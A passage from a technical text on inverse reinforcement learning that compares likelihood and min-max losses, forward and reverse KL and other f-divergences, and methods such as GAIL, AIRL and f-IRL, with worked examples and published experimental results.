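$$\underbrace{J^*(r)-\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{min-max loss}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t}_{\text{correction}}=\underbrace{-\beta\sum_{t=1}^T\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\beta\,\times\,\text{likelihood loss}}.$$

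It holds for every trajectory and every reward. The correction measures luck, and is positive when the environment took the agent to states that were better under the candidate reward than expected given its actions.

### When the losses agree

Given the state and action, $\delta_t$ has mean zero, whatever policy chose the action. Averaging the identity over the demonstrator's true distribution therefore gives $L^{\mathrm{MM}}(r)=\beta L(r)$ for every reward in the family, so the two population losses have the same minimisers. Like the gradient derivation, the proof by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour doesn't assume the demonstrator is soft-optimal, but it assumes the learner plans with the true transition probabilities. Otherwise $\delta_t$ doesn't have mean zero, and the losses can differ even with unlimited data.

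With discounting, the identity holds only if each action's log-probability is discounted by the same factor as its reward. Zeng and colleagues define their likelihood this way. The ordinary likelihood, which economists use, weights every action equally, so the values do not cancel for a discounted agent. Maximizing either likelihood still recovers the right policy if the family contains it, but otherwise the two can give different rewards.

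On a finite log, the losses agree if transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, because then every $\delta_t$ is zero. For route data on a road network, for example, the choice of loss makes no difference once the trip's origin is given. The losses also agree on any log if the family consists of log-policy rewards, because then every $V_t$ is zero.

A random starting state needs a little more care. Only $\delta_0$ remains, and the identity becomes

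$$\beta\hat L(r)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[V_1(s_1)\big]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_t r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is the min-max loss of a process whose starting states occur with the same frequencies as in the log. Replacing the true starting distribution with the observed one therefore makes the losses equal again.

The replacement can matter a lot in a small log. For example, we can take only the second step of the running example, with $\beta=1$, and have the process start in $x$ or $y$ with probability 1/2 each. In ten trajectories, seven start in $x$, where the demonstrator plays $a$ four times, and three start in $y$, where the demonstrator plays $a$ twice. Maximum likelihood matches the frequencies of $a$ within each state, 4/7 and 2/3, which gives $\theta=(0.29,0.69)$. The min-max loss with the true starting distribution matches the total counts instead. Visits to $x$ with action $a$ make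 up 0.4 of the log, but the process starts in $x$ only half the time, so the learner must play $a$ there with probability 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.4 in $y$. The resulting $\theta=(1.39,-0.41)$ implies that the demonstrator dislikes $a$ in $y$, even though the demonstrator chose it there two times out of three. This error arises entirely because seven trajectories happened to start in $x$.

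The same replacement works for random transitions. If the learner plans with the log's transition frequencies at each step, every average correction is zero and the losses coincide. But this makes the likelihood depend on a model of the environment that may be badly wrong when the log is small. For example, if the log contains only one play of $b$, and it leads to $y$, the model would predict that $b$ always leads to $y$.

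### A log on which they disagree

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built the running example to show how random transitions can affect the likelihood. Suppose the log contains one trajectory, in which the agent plays $b$ in $x$, lands in $y$ and plays $a$. With $\beta=1$, the second-step values are $V_2(x)=\log(1+e^{\theta_x})$ and $V_2(y)=\log(1+e^{\theta_y})$. The agent expected the average of the two after playing $b$ and got $V_2(y)$, so the correction is $\tfrac12\big(V_2(y)-V_2(x)\big)$.

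At $\theta=(2,4)$ the second-step values are 2.127 and 4.018. The first-step action values are therefore 4.018 for $a$ and 3.073 for $b$, and their smoothed maximum is $J^*=4.346$. The trajectory's return is 4, which leaves a min-max loss of 0.346. The correction is $4.018-3.073=0.946$ before rounding, and the two add up to 1.292. The same calculation at three other rewards gives the remaining rows:

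| Reward $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ | Min-max loss | Correction | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |
| (6, 3) | 1.731 | −1.477 | 0.254 |

The min-max loss is convex in the reward, for the same reason that the dual function $D$ is convex in $\theta$. Its value at the midpoint of any two rewards is therefore at most the average of its values at those rewards. For example, the midpoint between $(2,4)$ and $(-4,2)$ is $(-1,3)$, where the loss is 0.275, below the average of 0.386 at the two ends.

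The likelihood loss fails the test because its value at the midpoint, 1.643, is higher than at either end. It therefore isn't even quasiconvex, so a downhill search can get stuck on the wrong side of a hump. The hump comes from the first action. The model gives $b$ a probability of 0.280 at $(2,4)$ and 0.258 at $(-4,2)$, but only 0.203 at the midpoint. The value of $x$ is a curved function of $\theta_x$, and it is only 0.313 at the midpoint, although its average over the two ends is 1.073. This low value makes $b$, which gambles on reaching $x$, look like a poor choice at the midpoint.

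This example proves that the likelihood can fail to be convex, but it also has the most extreme mismatch possible between recorded and expected transitions. In a log where the demonstrator plays $b$ a total of $k$ times and lands in $y$ on $m$ of them, the average correction is

$$\frac{m-k/2}{n}\,\big(V_2(y)-V_2(x)\big).$$

The multiplier is 0.5 for the single trajectory. With a thousand trajectories from the demonstrator whose reward is $(0,2)$, $k$ is about 328 and $m$ typically differs from $k/2$ by about nine, so the multiplier is around 0.009. Over a bounded range of rewards in this small family, a correction that small cannot outweigh the curvature of the min-max loss. This is less certain in families with many parameters, because a log may contain only a few transitions that give information about each parameter.

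The difference in the last row of the table matters more for what the learner infers. The min-max loss is much lower at $(-1,3)$ than at $(6,3)$, while the likelihood loss is much lower at $(6,3)$. With the min-max loss, the learner tries to match the observed trajectory, which visited $y$ and then took $a$, so a high $\theta_y$ and a low $\theta_x$ fit well. With the likelihood loss, the learner tries to explain the agent's choices. The agent could have reached $y$ for certain by playing $a$, but it gambled on reaching $x$, so it probably preferred $x$ and was unlucky. This second interpretation explains the decision better, though one trajectory is weak evidence for either.

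### The likelihood gradient and feature expectations

On a finite log, the gap between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the learner's is always the gradient of the min-max loss, up to sign, as it was for $D$. Papers often call this gap the gradient of the likelihood.

For the likelihood, let $Q^\phi_t(s,a)$ be the expected total of the features from step $t$ onwards if the agent plays $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi^\theta$, and let $V^\phi_t(s)$ be the same total when $\pi^\theta$ chooses the action at step $t$ as well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that

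$$-\beta\nabla\hat L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_t\big(Q^\phi_t(s_t,a_t)-V^\phi_t(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Each recorded action contributes the features the learner expects given that action, minus those it expected before the action. The next state changes where the later terms start, but no term includes the change in expected features that comes from reaching that state by chance.

For the single trajectory at $\theta=(2,4)$, the recorded features are $(0,1)$ and the learner's expected features are $(0.123,0.845)$. A step down the min-max loss moves $\theta$ in the direction of the feature gap, recorded minus expected, which is $(-0.123,0.155)$. A step down the likelihood loss moves $\theta$ in the direction $(0.317,-0.336)$, which has the opposite sign in both coordinates. Using the feature gap as the likelihood gradient here therefore makes the likelihood worse.

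The common statement holds at a given $\theta$ exactly when the average correction has zero gradient there. That gradient is zero for the population losses, and also on any log with deterministic transitions if the starting state is fixed or the learner plans with the observed starting states. On other logs, the statement holds only approximately, with an error that shrinks as the log grows. For nonlinear rewards, the same conditions apply with the reward gradient $\nabla r^\theta$ in place of $\phi$.

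Zeng and colleagues state their version for the population likelihood, where it is correct. But if their algorithm repeatedly samples demonstrations from a fixed log, its updates on average follow the gradient of the empirical min-max loss, apart from the lag in the policy, even though the method is called maximum-likelihood IRL. This hardly affects their experiments, because the simulated robots move deterministically after a slightly randomised start. It would matter for data such as traffic or patient records, where the same action can have very different results.

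### Do all non-adversarial methods maximise likelihood?

Solving for a new policy after every change in the reward is often slow and unstable, so researchers have developed methods that avoid it, called non-adversarial methods. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that the canonical ones "all, explicitly or implicitly, optimize the likelihood of expert behavior", and that doing so is equivalent to minimising the return gap.

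Their proof of the equivalence uses expectations under the true demonstrator, so it establishes the population identity above. On a finite log with random transitions, the methods that update the reward by a feature gap minimise the min-max loss instead of maximising the likelihood. The claimed equivalence is also less exact for two of the methods it covers, SQIL and IQ-Learn. Both learn the action values $Q$ directly, and IQ-Learn then recovers a reward from them through the soft Bellman equation. Chen and colleagues describe both methods' objectives as regularised versions of the likelihood, and a regulariser generally changes which reward or policy is optimal.

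The third method is f-IRL, which compares how often the demonstrator and the learner visit each state. Chen and colleagues claim the equivalence only for its basic form, which uses rewards on states and the forward KL, and say that the gradient of that KL is proportional to the likelihood gradient. A small example shows that this is not true in general. An agent moves from the start to $A$ or $B$. From $A$ it moves to $C$ or $D$, and from $B$ only to $E$. The reward is $\theta$ in $C$ and zero elsewhere, and $\beta=1$, so the paths through $C$, $D$ and $E$ have probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, 1 and 1. The demonstrator takes the paths through $C$ and $E$ half the time each and never visits $D$.

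Maximum likelihood matches the visits to $C$, which requires $e^\theta=2$ and so $\theta=0.693$. The learner then visits $A$ with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the demonstrator. The KL between state visits penalises that excess separately, and its minimum is at $\theta=0.247$. Because the minima differ, the gradients of the two losses can't be proportional. No $\theta$ reproduces this demonstrator exactly; if one did, both losses would be smallest there. The unified view is therefore reliable for the population return gap, but it doesn't extend to every method labelled non-adversarial. For example, BC-IRL, which the paper includes in its survey of related work, minimises a squared error.

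Chen and colleagues use the identity to design an algorithm whose likelihood never falls from one reward update to the next. Each update maximises the return gap computed with the old policy, minus a penalty proportional to $\varepsilon$, the largest change in the reward at any state-action pair. The guarantee is correct but trivial, because the exact procedure never changes the reward. Changing the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ raises the gap by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, while the penalty is at least $2|\mathcal{A}|\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, so the penalty always outweighs the improvement. The practical version uses a much smaller penalty that adapts during training. It scored higher than every baseline on eight of nine simulated control tasks. This is good evidence for limiting the size of reward updates, but the evidence comes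 from the experiments and not from the theorem.

### Choosing between the losses when transitions are random

The main argument for the min-max loss is computational. With linear rewards, it is convex in $\theta$, and its gradient is easier to estimate because the learner only needs to run its policy from the start and count features. To estimate the likelihood gradient, the learner must find the expected features from every recorded state and action, which requires either a simulator that can restart from those states or a learned estimate of the values.

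The argument for the likelihood is that it uses the data better. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with an effective dimension, which acts like the number of parameters the learner has to estimate. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some reward in a linear family with $d$ identifiable parameters. The likelihood's effective dimension is $d$. For the min-max loss, after division by $\beta$ to put both on the same scale, their result is equivalent to

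$$d+\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\mathrm{dyn}}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{act}}^{-1}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_{\mathrm{act}}$ is the part of the covariance of the trajectory's total features that comes from the agent's choices and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{dyn}}$ is the part that comes from the environment. In a long log, the average excess KL divergence is this number divided by $2n$. The extra term is zero for a deterministic environment and grows as the environment's randomness swamps the agent's.

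In the running example with the demonstrator at $(0,2)$, the effective dimension is 2.67 for the min-max loss and 2 for the likelihood, so the min-max learner needs about a third more trajectories for the same accuracy. The gap is larger if the demonstrator gambles more. At $\theta=(4,0)$, the demonstrator plays $b$ with probability 0.84, and the min-max dimension rises to 7.1. The learner then needs about 3.6 times as many trajectories as it would with the likelihood.

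Convexity also doesn't guarantee that the min-max loss has a minimum. Suppose the single trajectory had reached $x$ instead and the agent had played $a$ there. No policy can reach $x$ at the second step more than half the time, so as $\theta_x$ grows, the recorded return grows faster than the best expected return and the loss falls without limit. At $(10,0)$ the loss is −4.64.

A flexible reward family makes this worse. Suppose the learner adds $c$ to the reward for both actions in $y$ at the second step, and subtracts the expected value of that bonus at the first step, which is $c$ for action $a$ and $c/2$ for action $b$. This is potential shaping, so it leaves the soft-optimal policy, the likelihood and $J^*$ unchanged. But it raises the return by $c/2$ for trajectories that play $b$ and land in $y$, and lowers it by $c/2$ for those that play $b$ and land in $x$. Unless the log contains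 equal numbers of each, the learner can lower the min-max loss without limit by increasing or decreasing $c$, without changing its predictions. A min-max learner with a neural-network reward and random transitions therefore needs a limit on the size of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour impose one in their analysis by bounding $\theta$.

For a small linear family and a long log, the learner can get most of both advantages by minimising the min-max loss and then taking one Newton step on the likelihood from that point. Under standard regularity conditions, if the starting estimate is good enough, the resulting estimate is as accurate as full maximum likelihood in the limit of many trajectories. This classical result doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for a log of realistic size. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally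 tractable when transitions are random, even with finitely many states and actions.

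## Choosing what to match and by which divergence

The likelihood loss and the min-max loss agree on average because both equal the forward KL between whole trajectory distributions, up to scale and a constant. A learner could instead compare how often each state occurs, for example, and could use a different divergence. These are separate choices, but many papers change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produced a result.

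### What the learner can match

The learner can match the demonstrator's actions in given states, its whole trajectories, its occupancy measure, or only the states it visits. Trajectories carry the most information. But in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) point out that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so estimating a general divergence between trajectory distributions takes far too many samples. Most methods for large problems therefore compare occupancy measures, which average over all steps.

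Matching states alone is useful when the demonstrations contain no actions. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, give the example of teaching a robot arm, whose joints differ from a person's, from recordings of a person's hand positions. The target distribution can also be specified without demonstrations. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, trained a simulated arm to trace a sine curve by specifying where its tip should spend time.

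The disadvantage is that states may provide little information about the reward. In the running example, the demonstrator with reward $(0,2)$ reaches $y$ at the second step with probability 0.836. The reward $(2,3.53)$ gives the same probability because it raises the values of $x$ and $y by the same amount, so no divergence between state distributions can distinguish the two rewards. However, an agent with the second reward plays $a$ in $x$ with probability 0.88, compared with 0.5 for the demonstrator.

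### Forward KL over trajectories is the cloning loss

The KL divergence has a chain rule. For two variables $x$ and $y$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x,y)\,\|\,Q(x,y)\big)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x)\,\|\,Q(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y\mid x)\,\|\,Q(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Along a trajectory, the starting and transition terms cancel as before, so the forward KL is a sum of action terms:

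$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\pi^E}\,\|\,P^{\pi}\big)=\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu^E_t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^E_t(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

This KL divergence equals the population loss of behavioural cloning minus the demonstrator's causal entropy, which does not depend on the learner. For the learner with zero reward in the running example, the cloning loss is 1.386 and the demonstrator's entropy is 1.052, so the KL is 0.334.

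Under the forward KL, matching actions, as in cloning, and matching trajectories, as in maximum entropy methods, give the same loss. The methods differ in that reward learning considers only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the family, while cloning can consider any policy. This restriction determines what the learner does in states that the log doesn't cover.

The same argument for the reverse KL gives

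$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\pi}\,\|\,P^{\pi^E}\big)=\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu^\pi_t}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^E_t(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The average is now over states that the learner visits, and the formula needs the demonstrator's action probabilities there. A fixed log may not contain those states, so Ke and colleagues propose asking the demonstrator. DAgger, an older method, also asks the demonstrator what to do in states the learner has reached, but compares the answers with the learner's actions by forward KL. Ke and colleagues point out that a learner trained this way could drive straight off a race track and still have a low loss, because it imitates the demonstrator's advice perfectly once it is off the track, even though the demonstrator would never have been there.

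### How the occupancy KL is related

Applying the chain rule to the occupancy measure at each step splits it into a state term and an action term. Summing over steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu^E_t\,\|\,\mu^\pi_t\big)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\pi^E}\,\|\,P^{\pi}\big)+\sum_{t=1}^T D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu^E_t(s)\,\|\,\mu^\pi_t(s)\big),$$

where $\mu_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$. For the zero-reward learner, the left side is 0.356. The extra 0.022 arises because this learner reaches $y$ with probability 0.75 instead of 0.836.

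Practical methods usually combine the steps into one average occupancy measure, $\rho(s,a)=\frac1T\sum_t\mu_t(s,a)$. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between average occupancies is never larger than the divergence between trajectory distributions. This is because drawing a state-action pair from $\rho$ is the same as drawing a trajectory and keeping one step at random, and discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

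For the forward KL and policies that do not depend on the step, combining this bound with the chain rule gives

$$\tfrac1T D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\pi^E}\,\|\,P^{\pi}\big)\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^E\,\|\,\rho^\pi\big)\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\pi^E}\,\|\,P^{\pi}\big).$$

The left end is the average cloning error per step, and the gap between it and the middle is the mismatch in states, which can be up to $T-1$ times that error. Over a thousand steps, a policy that clones each action quite well can still reach the wrong states. But if the population cloning loss is close to its minimum, the states must nearly match as well.

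### f-divergences and their lower bound

Both KLs belong to a larger class. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the f-divergence between the demonstrator's distribution $P$ and the learner's distribution $Q$ is

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\Big[f\Big(\frac{P}{Q}\Big)\Big].$$

To calculate this, the learner would need the ratio $P/Q$, but it usually has only samples. The standard solution uses the convex conjugate of $f$, defined as $f^*(t)=\sup_u\,(tu-f(u))$. Since $f$ is convex, $f(u)\ge tu-f^*(t)$ for every $t$. Choosing a value $t=g(x)$ for each outcome $x$, and averaging over $Q$, gives

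$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[g(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f^*(g(x))].$$

Both averages can come from samples. The learner makes the bound as tight as it can by searching for the best test function $g$, usually a neural network. The bound is exact when $g=f'(P/Q)$. With $u=P/Q$, the common cases are:

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | $f^*(t)$ | Best test function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u\log u$ | $e^{t-1}$ | $1+\log u$ |
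| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | $-1-\log(-t)$ | $-1/u$ |
| Jensen–Shannon, doubled | $u\log u-(1+u)\log\frac{1+u}{2}$ | $-\log(2-e^t)$ | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | $t$, for $\lvert t\rvert\le\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12\operatorname{sign}(u-1)$ |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from $P$ and from $Q$ to their equal mixture, and is always finite. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Its bound is a difference between two averages of $g$. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, note that this bound has the same form as the min-max loss without its entropy term, with $g$ as a reward of limited size.

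Minimising a lower bound is risky because the bound can be small even when the divergence is large. The reverse KL is especially difficult because its best test function, $-Q/P$, is unbounded where the demonstrator rarely goes, and Ke and colleagues warn that estimating it may take exponentially many samples.

### Which method minimises what

Several well-known methods train a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. They reward the policy for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. GAIL, introduced by Ho and Ermon in 2016, returns only a policy. AIRL, a 2018 variant, is designed to return a reward too. Ghasemipour and colleagues built another version, FAIRL, to use the forward KL. The table lists the objectives attributed to these and other methods in the literature.

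| Method | What it matches | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Actions in the demonstrator's states (equivalently, trajectories) | Forward KL |
| Maximum entropy reward learning | Trajectories | Forward KL |
| DAgger | Actions in states from earlier rounds | Forward KL |
| GAIL | Average occupancy | Jensen–Shannon, minus an entropy bonus |
| AIRL | Average occupancy | Reverse KL (disputed) |
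| FAIRL | Average occupancy | Forward KL |
| f-IRL | States | Any f-divergence |

AIRL's original derivation starts from the likelihood, which would put trajectories and forward KL in its row. But Arenz and Neumann show that AIRL's reward gradient equals the likelihood gradient only once the learner has converged and matches the demonstrator perfectly. The reverse-KL label comes from Ghasemipour and colleagues, whose proof assumes an unrestricted discriminator. *f-IRL* objects that the original AIRL restricts its discriminator by building it from a candidate reward and the current policy.

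The objection matters more for the reward than for the policy. If the candidate reward can be any function and training finds the best one each round, the policy still receives $\log(\rho^E/\rho^\pi)$ for each state-action pair, as in the reverse-KL version. But the candidate reward changes whenever the policy does, so it isn't a fixed description of what the demonstrator wants. Arenz and Neumann also arrive at the reverse KL by showing that AIRL's policy step minimises an upper bound on it. The reverse-KL label is reasonable for AIRL with a flexible discriminator, but less so if the reward family is small.

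### Why matching states is not maximum likelihood

The A–B example in the previous section disproved the claim by Chen and colleagues that f-IRL with the forward KL maximises the likelihood. The gradient shows where the two objectives part. Let $w(s)=\rho^E(s)/\rho^\theta(s)$ be the ratio of the demonstrator's average state frequency to the learner's. For a reward on states, *f-IRL* derives

$$-\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^E(s)\,\|\,\rho^\theta(s)\big)=\frac{1}{\beta T}\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{t'=1}^T\operatorname{Cov}\big(w(s_t),\nabla r^\theta(s_{t'})\big),$$

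with covariances over the learner's trajectories. (The derivation uses the 2008 formula for trajectory probabilities, so it is exact for deterministic transitions but not for random ones.)

Suppose no state can occur at two different steps. Then $w(s_t)$ averages to 1 at each step, and the terms with $t=t'$ add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi^E}\big[\nabla r^\theta(s_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi^\theta}\big[\nabla r^\theta(s_t)\big]\Big),$$

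which is the likelihood gradient multiplied by $\beta$. The terms with $t\ne t'$ are extra, and in general they don't cancel. In the A–B example at the maximum-likelihood value $\theta=0.693$, the same-step terms sum to zero, as they should. The covariance between $w$ at the first step and the reward gradient at the second is −0.167. To reach $C$, which the reward favours, the learner must go through $A$, which it already visits too often. The state KL therefore pushes $\theta$ down, towards its own minimum at 0.247.

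If states can recur, the same problem appears in a different form. The covariance between $w$ and the reward gradient over all visited states splits into a within-trajectory part and a between-trajectory part. The likelihood gradient uses both parts, but f-IRL's gradient uses only the between-trajectory part. In their proof, Chen and colleagues treat the average covariance within trajectories as the whole covariance. The two gradients agree up to scale for a one-step problem, and both vanish when the learner matches the demonstrator, since $w$ is then 1 everywhere.

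### Covering every mode or choosing one

If some reward in the family reproduces the demonstrator's distribution exactly, every divergence in the table of f-divergences is zero at that reward and positive at any reward that produces a different distribution. With unlimited data, the choice of divergence therefore affects the learned behaviour only when no reward in the family reproduces that distribution.

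Take a single choice among the actions −1, 0 and 1. The demonstrator picks them with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, like a driver who swerves left or right around an obstacle and seldom goes straight. The learner assumes the reward $r(a)=-2(a-\mu)^2$ with $\beta=1$, so it expects a single preferred direction $\mu$. Its soft-optimal policy is

$$q(a)=\frac{e^{-2a^2+4\mu a}}{1+e^{-2+4\mu}+e^{-2-4\mu}}.$$

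The forward KL depends on $\mu$ only through the expected log-probability, $\mathbb{E}_P[\log q(a)]$. The demonstrator's average action is zero, so the term $4\mu a$ averages to zero, and the best fit is the $\mu$ that minimizes the denominator, which is $\mu=0$. The reverse KL has a local maximum at $\mu=0$ and two equal minima at about $\pm0.86$.

| $\mu$ | Probabilities of −1, 0, 1 | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
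|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107, 0.787, 0.107 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 0.27 |
| 0.86 | 0.001, 0.192, 0.807 | 2.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

Minimising the forward KL therefore produces a driver that goes straight at the obstacle 79% of the time. Minimising the reverse KL produces one that swerves to one side 81% of the time, and which side depends on where the search starts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives nearly the same answer as the reverse KL, with minima near $\pm0.83$.

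These tendencies are usually called mode-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. The forward KL heavily penalizes a policy for giving low probability to something the demonstrator often does. For example, a policy with $\mu=0.86$ almost never plays −1, which the demonstrator plays 45% of the time. The reverse KL heavily penalizes a policy for often doing something the demonstrator rarely does, but only lightly penalizes it for ignoring one of the modes.

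Neither reward captures what the demonstrator wants. With $\beta$ near zero, an agent using the first reward always goes straight. An agent using the second always swerves the same way, which is safer here. But if that side were blocked, it would hit the obstacle, because the second reward gives −1.5 for hitting the obstacle and −6.9 for swerving the other way.

If each action has its own free reward, the learner can set $r(-1)=r(1)=\log 4.5=1.50$ and $r(0)=0$, which reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Both KLs are then zero, and the disagreement vanishes. Letting the learner fit the coefficient −2 would also be enough, as long as the coefficient could become positive. Even freeing only $\beta$ would remove most of the disagreement. As $\beta$ grows, the policy approaches uniform choice, with a forward KL of 0.15 and a reverse KL of 0.20, both lower than any KL in the table. The large difference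 between the divergences in this example therefore depends on fixing both the shape of the reward and the amount of noise in advance.

The example also shows that the variational bound can mislead when the test function is too restricted. Suppose the test function for the forward KL can only be linear in the action. At $\mu=0$ the learner and demonstrator have the same average action, so the best such function gives a bound of zero, and the learner appears to match the demonstrator perfectly even though the true KL is 1.09.

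### What experiments have found

Ke and colleagues tested mode-seeking on a three-action problem much like this one. The demonstrator chooses $a$ and $b$ half the time each and never $c$. The learner has three possible policies: always $a$, always $b$, or a mixture that plays $a$ and $b$ with probability 0.28 each and $c$ with probability 0.44. The forward KL is 0.58 for the mixture and infinite for the other two. The reverse KL is infinite for the mixture and 0.69 for the other two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL uses, is slightly lower for the mixture, at 0.184 compared with 0.216, but the order reverses if the mixture plays $a$ and $b$ with probability less than 0.25 each. So the finding that GAIL's divergence averages between modes depends on the mixture's probabilities, and in the driving example above, minimising the same divergence led the learner to pick one side.

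They found the same pattern in a 3 by 3 grid with an undesirable centre, where the demonstrator went around either side. They enumerated the policies and found that the reverse KL was smallest for one that kept to a single side, while the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergences were smallest for policies that mixed the routes. When they compared estimates from samples with the true values, the estimates of the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were often much too low, in part because samples from the learner miss any actions it never takes.

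In their larger tests, on six simulated robots, the reverse-KL method did better than GAIL on three and about the same on the other three. These tests give less evidence about modes because the demonstrations came from trained policies with a single style. Ke and colleagues also mixed in the true reward, with a weight of 20%, to stop both methods getting stuck.

Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why discriminator methods beat cloning when demonstrations are scarce. The reason could be that those methods also match states, or that they use more mode-seeking divergences. FAIRL separates the two explanations because its objective equals the cloning loss per step plus the forward KL between state distributions, up to a constant. The researchers trained demonstrators for four simulated robots, kept every twentieth step of each trajectory, and ran each method with three random seeds. The table gives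 average returns when the learner always takes its most likely action.

| Method and number of demonstrations | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| Reverse KL, 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| Forward KL, 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning, 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| Reverse KL, 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
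| Forward KL, 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |

The direction of the KL does not explain the advantage over cloning. When the learners sampled their actions instead, the forward-KL version scored higher in all twelve comparisons, but Ghasemipour and colleagues report that with enough tuning either version can beat the other. They conclude that matching states is the main cause of the advantage. That is plausible, but the discriminator methods also collect new experience in the environment throughout training, while cloning uses only the thinned-out log. The cloning results are also erratic, with the Walker score falling from 1,804 to 726 as the demonstrations increase from 4 to 32. Because the demonstrators again had a single style, the experiment could not test whether seeking a mode helps when there are several styles.

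*f-IRL* gives a cleaner comparison because it used one algorithm with three divergences between state distributions. With a single demonstration, the forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon versions all reached 92–95% of the demonstrator's return on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and 89–90% on Walker. They differed clearly only on Ant, where they reached 82%, 63% and 77% respectively. With 16 demonstrations, forward and reverse KL were close on Ant too, at 84% and 81%. The algorithm mixed the demonstrator's trajectories into its gradient estimate to speed up learning, so these runs did not follow the stated divergences exactly.

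The 2025 benchmark by Chen and colleagues includes cloning, GAIL, AIRL and f-IRL, mostly with one demonstration per task, but these methods differ in far more than their divergence. Implementation can matter more than any of the choices in this section. In the original f-IRL experiments, every version of f-IRL reached at least 93% of the demonstrator's return on HalfCheetah. In the benchmark, f-IRL scored about zero on HalfCheetah using demonstrations from those experiments. An experiment to settle whether mode-seeking helps would have to change only the divergence and use demonstrators who solve the same task in several different ways.

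## Learning a reward through a discriminator or a value function

Discriminator methods minimise a divergence by training a classifier and a policy against each other. How a method builds its classifier determines whether the classifier still contains a reward that another agent could use after training. The returns in the last section don't show this, because they measure only how good the resulting policies are.

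### GAIL's penalty and its conjugate

GAIL starts from the min-max game but lets the reward be any function of state and action. In so large a family, the reward player could punish every deviation from the log without limit, sampling noise included. Ho and Ermon therefore add a convex penalty $\psi(r)$. Per step, with $\bar H(\pi)$ for the policy's average entropy, the game becomes

$$\min_r\max_\pi\;\psi(r)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}[r]+\beta\bar H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[r].$$

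The objective is convex in the reward and concave in the occupancy measure, so the players can move in either order. For a fixed policy, the lowest value the reward player can reach for the terms containing $r$ is $-\psi^*(\rho^E-\rho^\pi)$, where

$$\psi^*(x)=\sup_r\Big(\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big)$$

is the convex conjugate of the penalty. The policy player is then minimising $\psi^*(\rho^E-\rho^\pi)-\beta\bar H(\pi)$, so choosing a penalty on rewards amounts to choosing a measure of mismatch between behaviours.

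GAIL's penalty allows only positive rewards, for which it is

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}\big[r-\log(1-e^{-r})\big].$$

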